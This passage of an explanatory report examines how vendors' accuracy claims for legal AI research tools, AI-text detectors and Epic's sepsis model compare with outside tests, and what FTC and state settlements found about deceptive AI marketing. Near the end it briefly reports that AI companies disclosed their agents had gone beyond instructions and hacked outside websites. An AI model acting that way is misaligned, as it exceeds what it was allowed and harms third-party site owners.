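In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Law firms therefore worried about hallucinations (false statements that an AI model presents as fact), and vendors promised to prevent them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations through checks that "ensure our answers are grounded in good law". Both companies relied on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database and the model writes an answer from the documents retrieved.

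*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these products in spring 2024. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions beforehand, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the products look bad. The set included bar exam questions, points on which courts disagree, and questions based on a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its key points.

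| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | About 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model that the researchers used for comparison.

The first version of the study didn't include the Westlaw tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. Critics called the comparison unfair. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations in the Westlaw tool but had tested Practical Law instead. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, the manager responsible for Practical Law explained that the company had designed it to search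 its own practice guides and decline unrelated questions, which is a good explanation for why 62% of its answers were incomplete.

Thomson Reuters said, correctly, that the researchers had tested the wrong product. It then gave them access to the Westlaw tool and expected good results, but the new test didn't help its case. The tool answered about twice as many questions accurately as Practical Law, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and the extra length left more room for mistakes.

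LexisNexis disputed what counts as a hallucination. It said in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its promise was "not perfection", only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. On that reading, a link just has to lead to a real document. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. The citation passes LexisNexis's test, and the company's claim is true, or close to true, in that narrower sense. But few lawyers would expect that answer from a product advertised as "100% hallucination-free". LexisNexis seems to have softened the wording since, because its page has "authority-backed" where Magesh and colleagues quoted "hallucination-free".

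LexisNexis also told LawNext that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the tests, and that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, though it didn't say how much lower.

Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior one had settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the researchers had used types of questions that customers rarely or never ask. That might explain the gap between the company's figure and the researchers' 42%, because Magesh and colleagues wrote difficult questions on purpose and don't present their results as the error rate in everyday use. Incomplete answers can't explain the whole gap, since counting them all as accurate would only raise the 42% to 67%.

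A promise to "ensure" good answers is much easier to refute than a figure of 90%, because one counterexample is enough. In one answer, the Westlaw tool described Nebraska's highest court as reversing a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. The promise was therefore false for the product as it worked in May 2024, though the 90% figure may have been true. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, later recommended the term "errors" instead of "hallucinations", because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. That wording would have made the original claims harder to misread.

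A newer test suggests that legal AI has improved a lot, though it doesn't cover the same products. *VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, tested three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. An answer counted as accurate only if nothing in it was wrong. The four AI products scored within four points of each other, and all beat the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi advertised its accuracy of 80% against the lawyers' 71%. A firm that already pays for ChatGPT would probably care more that the legal products scored within four points of it.

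Alexi's 80% isn't comparable with the 65% for Lexis+ AI, because the questions and graders were different. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing from the Vals study. At least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withhold their scores, the published ones will tend to make the products look better than they are. Grossman's wary buyer would assume the unpublished score was bad.

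### AI detectors sold to universities

AI detectors estimate whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Universities mainly want to know a detector's false positive rate, which is how often it flags honest work. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives the company's rate on academic essays as 1 in 25,000. It calculates that a university with 100,000 papers a year would get 4 false flags from Pangram and 500 from Turnitin, based on Turnitin's own figure. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram also advertises 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, and that GPTZero advertises 99.76% average accuracy with a false positive rate of 0.08%.

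Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector classifies correctly, and it can hide false accusations. With a false positive rate of 1%, 10,000 honest essays produce 100 false accusations. Suppose the same detector catches 90% of AI-written essays, and two universities each receive 10,000 honest essays plus some that AI wrote:

| | University with 500 AI-written essays | University with 50 AI-written essays |
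|---|---|---|
| Honest essays flagged | 100 | 100 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Share of flagged essays that are honest | 18% | 69% |

Accuracy is higher at the second university, yet most of the students under suspicion there did nothing wrong. Pangram's page for universities is more useful than a headline accuracy figure because it states the false positive rate and the number of papers it amounts to.

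Outside tests have largely confirmed that Pangram and GPTZero rarely flag human writing. Epoch AI, a research group, tested both in June 2026 on 495 human-written passages published before ChatGPT existed, and neither flagged any. A third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19, mostly fiction. Pangram and GPTZero also flagged none of the 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that Karr and colleagues tested. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts.

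The evidence closest to student essays comes from Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's program, submitted over about three years before ChatGPT and three years after. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the earlier essays. Despite fears prompted by earlier research, they also found no evidence that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often.

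These tests are too small to show that Pangram's error rate is as low as 1 in 25,000. When a test of n texts produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 306 abstracts, that is about 1%. Supporting Pangram's figure would take about 75,000 human texts with no false flags. The one error in 5,000 is consistent with the claim, but also with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

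Outside tests give less support to claims about detecting AI text, and the results depend heavily on how the text was produced. The table combines tests by Epoch AI with those that Karr and colleagues ran on abstracts from 2023 to 2025.

| How the AI text was produced | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| From a basic prompt (Epoch AI) | 0% | 1% |
| As a new abstract for an existing article (Karr and colleagues) | 2.7% | 14.9% |
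| In imitation of a particular author (Epoch AI) | 10% | 11% |
| By rewriting a human abstract (Karr and colleagues) | 19.9% | 51.5% |
| By any of Karr and colleagues' methods, then through a "humanizer" | 96.6% | 96.1% |

A humanizer is a program that rewrites AI text so that detectors miss it. Pangram's 99.98% figure may well be true for text from a basic prompt, but a student who wants to avoid getting caught can use a humanizer. This is another case where the vendor's claim covers less than the buyer is likely to assume.

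Pangram's case also has some outside support here. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram still caught nearly all AI text after the humanizer StealthGPT had rewritten it. Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, and newer software, so both results can be right. Pangram's *Case Studies* quotes Jabarian and Imas's conclusion that Pangram was the only detector to meet a strict limit on false positives without missing much AI text. But Jabarian and Imas didn't expect their results to last, and they recommended routine audits because detectors, models and humanizers all keep changing.

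Karr and colleagues are too harsh on the detector vendors in one respect. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Karr and colleagues call these rates inconsistent with the vendors' claims of false positive rates below 1%, but they also acknowledge that the abstracts' writers may have used AI, so the flags aren't confirmed errors. Neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts in the same four subjects, so real AI use probably explains much of the increase.

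Karr and colleagues' stronger complaint is that detectors flag students who write their own work and use AI to polish it. When an AI model rewrote a human abstract, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Whether these are mistakes depends on the university's rules. The prompt asked for a rewrite that would "sound better and more human-like", which goes well beyond fixing grammar. Pangram also sells separate labels for light and moderate AI assistance, but Karr and colleagues reduced each score to a yes or no, so they didn't test whether those labels work. Their results are still a good argument against punishing students on the basis of one score.

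### A sepsis model sold to hospitals

Epic, which makes software for patient records, sells hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospital leaders decide whether to use it. Epic describes the model's performance with a measure called AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

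Outside researchers have evaluated both versions of the model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tests version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

| Version | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC |
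|---|---|---|
| Version 1, released in 2018 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Version 2, released in 2022 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis prediction tool did much worse in outside testing than Epic had reported, partly because Epic and the outside researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher from a critical 2021 study accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which don't show doctors or patients what they need to know. Version 1 also used antibiotic orders in its predictions. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so a warning at that point helps less.

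Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the 2021 study "does not reflect the performance of our updated model" (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*). In 2026, it made a similar point about the meta-analysis to TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). Wong and colleagues ran both versions at the same hospitals, and version 2 did better at every one, which supports Epic's response. However, more than 100 healthcare organizations still used version 1 in August 2025, so the old results were still relevant to them.

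Version 2 is the clearest case of an outside test confirming a vendor's figure, but a hospital that relied on the AUROC alone could be unprepared for the false alarms. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. Most patients don't have sepsis, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms, as it does with the detectors.

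The confirmation is also narrower than the table suggests. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count wasn't available yet, which excluded 30% of sepsis patients at the University of Michigan. They also used the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which version 2 learns from, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so their results don't show how well version 2 predicts sepsis under other definitions.

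A product can also fall short of its vendor's figures and still be useful. In *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a sepsis model for children performed worse in two emergency departments than its vendor had reported. After the hospitals introduced it, children with sepsis got fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average, though other changes over the same period might explain some of the improvement.

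### What the vendor told everyone else

Tests like these compare a claim with a product, and the researchers seldom check what the vendor told other readers. Thomson Reuters is a partial exception because its reply includes a different message about the tool's accuracy. While the company was publicly promising to avoid hallucinations, the home page of its Westlaw tool warned that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies". A law firm partner could have approved the subscription based on the promise without opening the product, while junior lawyers saw the warning every day. But Thomson Reuters says it also discussed inaccuracies with customers before the launch, so the partner may have known about them.

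Epic staff gave Wong and colleagues the company's figures for version 2 in a Microsoft Teams meeting. Hospital executives may have heard the same figures, better ones or none at all, and the study doesn't show whether anyone told them how many alerts would be false.

Researchers could fill this gap by collecting a vendor's other documents when they test its product. For an AI detector, they could check whether the sales pitch to a university's president and the manual for its misconduct staff both mention humanizers, which are tools that reword AI text to avoid detection. If only the manual mentions them, the vendor has tailored its claim. If neither does, the vendor has left out the limit for both audiences, and comparing the two documents without testing the product would not reveal the omission.

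## What regulators and courts have found

Outside researchers can report that a product doesn't match its vendor's claims, but only a regulator or a court can order the vendor to stop making them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. They have acted against several vendors that sold AI products to hospitals, schools and businesses. The four cases below ended in settlements, so they show what regulators alleged and what the vendors agreed to do, but no judge held a trial to decide whether the claims were false.

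### How the FTC decides that a claim is deceptive

In a policy statement addressed to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that it asks three questions:

1. Did the seller say, omit or do something that is likely to mislead? The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who actually fell for it.
2. Would it mislead a buyer who acts reasonably in the circumstances? A seller isn't responsible for the few people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.
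3. Is it material, meaning likely to affect what the buyer chooses or does?

The third question is close to the test for distinguishing shortening from selecting, which is whether the missing fact would change this reader's decision. The FTC presumes that express claims and anything that significantly involves health or safety are material, so a claim about a safeguard would usually pass this step without further evidence.

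Omissions are harder to judge, because a seller doesn't have to volunteer every useful fact, and leaving one out is deceptive only if it gives the buyer a misleading impression. The FTC tends to ignore puffery, which is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary buyers don't take it seriously. But it rejected a puffery defense from a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle".

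The insurance broker's email filter lets through 2% of test attacks in the text of emails and 20% of those in attachments. Here is how the FTC's test would probably treat five versions of the vendor's sales page:

| What the sales page contains | Probable result |
|---|---|
| "Stops 98% of prompt injections" | Deceptive, because it is false for attachments |
| "Stops 98% of prompt injections in the text of an email" | Deceptive if the vendor aims it at firms whose assistants open attachments |
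| "Strong safeguards" | Puffery, unless the rest of the page makes it sound like a fact |
| Nothing about prompt injection | Lawful, unless the product is unfit for the use the vendor sells it for |
| Both figures | Lawful, if the vendor's tests support them |

Two of the three versions that are probably lawful would tell the broker nothing.

When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. Terminally ill people, for example, may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. The FTC judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know.

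Suppose a vendor says its tool for summarising patient records makes a severe error in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, but the vendor didn't test it on handwritten notes. A hospital executive could reasonably conclude that dangerous mistakes will almost never happen at her hospital. The hospital's engineers would know that results vary between hospitals, so the vendor could probably leave that warning out of a technical report. But even the engineers couldn't know that handwritten notes weren't tested, so the vendor would have to disclose that to both groups. Under this standard, a one-page summary for executives may need a caveat that a long report for engineers doesn't.

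The outcome is less clear when several people make one purchase. If the broker's chief operating officer reads a misleading sales page and her engineers read an accurate system card, the vendor could argue that the broker had the facts. The FTC considers the whole transaction, including whether the missing information was available elsewhere. But it warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline, and that a seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. The system card would help the vendor's defence, but probably not enough for it to succeed.

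A claim can also have two reasonable meanings, one true and one false, in which case the FTC holds the seller responsible for the false one. This rule would have weakened LexisNexis's explanation that "hallucination-free" covered only its linked citations. LexisNexis could reply that its customers are lawyers, whose work requires them to read wording closely.

### Four settlements with vendors

The FTC's policy statement refers to "consumers", but the agency has also applied the statement's test to claims made to schools and businesses. The FTC brought three of the four cases below, and Texas brought the fourth, against Pieces Technologies.

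| Vendor | Claim | What the regulator alleged | Outcome | Did the vendor admit liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies, selling to hospitals | Severe hallucinations at a rate below 1 in 100,000 | The advertised error rates were "likely inaccurate" | A written assurance, no payment | No, it denied wrongdoing |
| Workado, selling an AI detector | 98% accuracy | About 53% on text that wasn't academic | An order to support its claims | The FTC's analysis mentions no admission |
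| accessiBe, selling to businesses | Makes any website meet accessibility guidelines | Errors on many customers' websites | An order and $1 million | No, it disagreed with the allegations |
| Evolv, selling to schools | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed weapons and up to 50% false alarms | An order, and some schools could cancel | It neither admitted nor denied the allegations |

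Pieces makes software that drafts summaries of patients' records. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. These limits are the same, so a hospital executive would need to know what "critical" and "severe" each meant. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, said the company's figures were "likely inaccurate". Pieces maintains that its error rate is accurate.

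If the rate is per summary, proving that it is below 1 in 100,000 would require Pieces to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error, by the same rule of thumb that applies to AI detectors. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and Pieces had announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Even if the claim was true, a rate just under 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54 severe errors in those summaries.

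The FTC says in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) that Workado advertised its AI-text detector as over 98% accurate on all types of text, although the underlying model could accurately classify only academic writing. Customers mostly submitted marketing text. Workado hadn't built or trained the model, and it hadn't tested the detector on the kind of text its customers used, according to the complaint quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*. Workado may therefore not have known how badly its product worked, but that is no defence, because the FTC requires sellers to have evidence for a claim when they make it.

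In its announcement, the FTC describes the 53% figure as accuracy on general-purpose content, which would make the detector little better than a coin toss. But in the analysis, it is the accuracy on AI-generated text. A detector that correctly identified 53% of AI texts and 99% of human ones would be right 76% of the time on an even mix. That is far below 98%, but the detector would still have some use.

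The FTC approved its final order against Workado on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. If Workado makes a claim about how well a detector works, it must describe its evidence on its web pages within a day. Customers of other vendors would benefit from the same rule.

### Limits in accessiBe's terms of service

The accessiBe case comes closest to showing a limit that appears in one document but is missing from another. The company sells a plug-in, accessWidget, to businesses that want to make their websites usable for people with disabilities and avoid lawsuits. In its *Complaint*, the FTC quotes a video promising that any business could comply with the leading accessibility guidelines in 48 hours for $490 a year.

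People who tested customers' websites by hand found that many didn't comply. On one site, a mortgage calculator showed a down payment of 20%, but a blind person's screen reader would have said only "text". The FTC alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the websites they tested.

The FTC also alleged that accessWidget didn't fix pages on other companies' domains, such as an outside payment page, and that it fixed PDFs, audio, video and several other kinds of content only if the customer bought extra services. The FTC said accessiBe buried any disclosure of these limits in its terms of service, blog posts and minor pages of its website. A customer's lawyer might have found the limits there, while the owner of the business saw only the promise of compliance.

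Regulators weren't entirely unanimous in objecting to this arrangement. Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, took no position on whether the rules require a business to make other companies' pages accessible. In his *Concurring Statement* (Ferguson, 2025), which a second commissioner joined, he supported the deception charge because of the alleged failures on customers' own websites. Including those failures therefore makes the case a weaker precedent.

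Business owners who looked for outside opinions of accessiBe could have found its advertising presented as independent reviews. The FTC alleged that the company paid $1,900 for one such review and approved it before publication. The agency also alleged that accessiBe hired a marketing company to produce similar reviews and push criticism further down Google's search results.

accessiBe said the allegations were largely based on "flawed testing methodologies and outdated information", according to PYMNTS's *FTC Alleges AccessiBe Made Deceptive Claims About Web Accessibility Tool*. On its own website, accessiBe said the dispute was about disclosing endorsements and about "caveats" to its claims, and that the FTC hadn't challenged its ability to make websites comply with US disability law. That may be a fair point about the law. But missing caveats are a serious matter for a customer with a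 website full of PDFs.

### Evolv's scanners in schools

According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its walk-through weapons scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of all students without a weapon set off the scanner, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 of them every morning.

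Evolv's claims that its scanners detect weapons and that they ignore harmless items might each have been roughly true at some setting. The scanners allegedly failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity and set off far more false alarms at higher sensitivity. A salesperson could tell the head of security how many weapons the scanners find and tell the principal how short the queues are, when each claim is true at a different setting. The order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires Evolv to have evidence for claims about detecting weapons, ignoring harmless items, and doing both at once.

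The second charge was about outside testing. Evolv promoted a report on its scanners as the work of a "fully independent third party", according to an earlier *Concurring Statement* (Ferguson, 2024). The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the testers to remove negative information from the report and sponsored lunches at the testers' conferences. A careful compliance officer who asked for outside evidence could have received this report and felt reassured.

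The settlement let some schools cancel contracts from April 2022 to June 2023, but it didn't refund what they had already paid. Ferguson explained that the Supreme Court had limited the FTC to orders about future conduct in this type of lawsuit. His colleague Melissa Holyoak thought even the right to cancel went too far.

Schools couldn't cancel if they had run a pilot of at least 30 days or bought 15 or more scanners. The FTC presumably thought these customers knew what they were getting. A pilot would reveal false alarms, because students carry laptops and water bottles every day. It probably wouldn't reveal missed knives, because staff usually wouldn't find out about them. The broker's trial could miss successful prompt injections for the same reason.

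### Florida's complaint and the FTC's investigation

In 2026, regulators turned to broader statements about safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable when it wasn't, and seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The lawsuit relies on Florida law, but the FTC's three questions still help sort the statements it quotes.

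- "Safety … is thus core to our mission" describes OpenAI's priorities. It would be hard to prove false without evidence of what the company's leaders really wanted.
- Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI could call this puffery, though some customers may have taken it literally.
- OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. This is the easiest of the three to challenge, because it concerns safety and targets a group that can't easily test it.

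Florida also objects that OpenAI's advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The advertisements showed people using it to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. As evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, the attorney general cites a study in which AI chatbots got about 45% of questions about world events wrong in some way. That study covered several chatbots and only the news, so it is weak evidence about how well ChatGPT keeps a farm's records.

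The missing warning is a better argument. OpenAI disclaims accuracy in its consumer terms, as Pandit and colleagues found for all six services they examined, but its advertisements left this out, much as in the accessiBe case. OpenAI has a better defence than accessiBe had, though, because the FTC considers how familiar the public is with a product, and many more people know that chatbots make mistakes than know that an accessibility plug-in skips PDFs.

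The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026). In the preceding months, AI companies had disclosed that their agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked outside websites. By October 15, the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026).

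Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC News report that the investigation concerned unfair or deceptive acts. Deception and unfairness cases would require different evidence. A deception case needs a statement or omission that could mislead a customer, but the owner of a hacked website may never have read anything that OpenAI or Anthropic wrote. An unfairness case would be about the harm itself. The investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing by either company.

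### Does liability make vendors more honest or just quieter?

The penalties in these cases were small, so they may not discourage vendors from making claims they can't support. accessiBe's $1 million penalty comes to about $6 for each of the 167,743 businesses and "industry leaders" it advertised as users, while its standard plan cost $490 a year. Pieces paid nothing, and Evolv lost only future fees from schools that chose to leave. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, penalties this small would do little to stop selective disclosure, especially if vendors rarely get caught.

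A second offence could cost a company much more. When the FTC announced the accessiBe settlement, it said that each violation of a final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744. Orders also create work and embarrassment for companies. Evolv, for example, had to email eligible schools to tell them that the FTC considered some of its marketing misleading.

After the Evolv and accessiBe cases, cautious lawyers might advise companies to write fewer warnings and run fewer tests. When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it acknowledged that the setting would still miss some knives, would set off more false alarms and might require more staff. This information was useful to schools, but the FTC cited it as evidence against Evolv's advertising. The complaint against accessiBe also included the company's internal test results.

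None of the four vendors got into trouble merely for admitting a limit. The FTC cited Evolv's warning because it contradicted the advertising, and Evolv could have avoided the contradiction by changing the advertising. Skipping tests doesn't help vendors that want to make specific claims, because Workado's lack of testing counted against it.

Vague claims are the main loophole, because a vendor that replaces "98% accurate" with "industry-leading accuracy" needs much less evidence. A vendor that makes no claim usually needs none. Tougher enforcement could therefore remove false numbers from sales pages without adding true ones. The Workado order has the same weakness, because the company has to publish its evidence only if it makes a claim.

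The FTC's investigation of AI developers could encourage or discourage them from disclosing incidents. If OpenAI and Anthropic think that disclosing incidents led to the subpoenas, they may disclose less next time. But *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connects the investigation with scrutiny of incidents that hadn't previously been disclosed. If the delay in disclosure led to the subpoenas, the companies have a reason to disclose incidents sooner.

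### Why the cases aren't typical

Regulators choose cases they think they can win, so their cases are a poor guide to how often vendors mislead. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI vendors, 50 make false claims and 300 make true claims that leave out an important limit. A regulator with time for four cases would probably choose all four from the 50, because false claims are easier to prove. Anyone who studied only those cases would think that vendors mislead mostly by making false claims, although misleading omissions were six times as common.

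Visible harm and precise numbers also attract attention. A stabbing makes the news, and a test can contradict a claim of 98% accuracy, but a prompt injection that forwards a customer's file may go unnoticed. Settlements can make the record overstate wrongdoing, because a company may settle a weak case to save money. accessiBe said that settling let it move forward "without this distraction", which doesn't show whether the allegations were true.

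Public advertising is also easier for regulators to find than private conversations. Much of the evidence against accessiBe came from its website, videos and social media posts. But regulators can also subpoena the sales presentations and questionnaire answers that researchers rarely get. If the FTC asks OpenAI and Anthropic for these materials and later publishes them, readers could see what each company told executives, compliance officers and engineers about the same safeguard.
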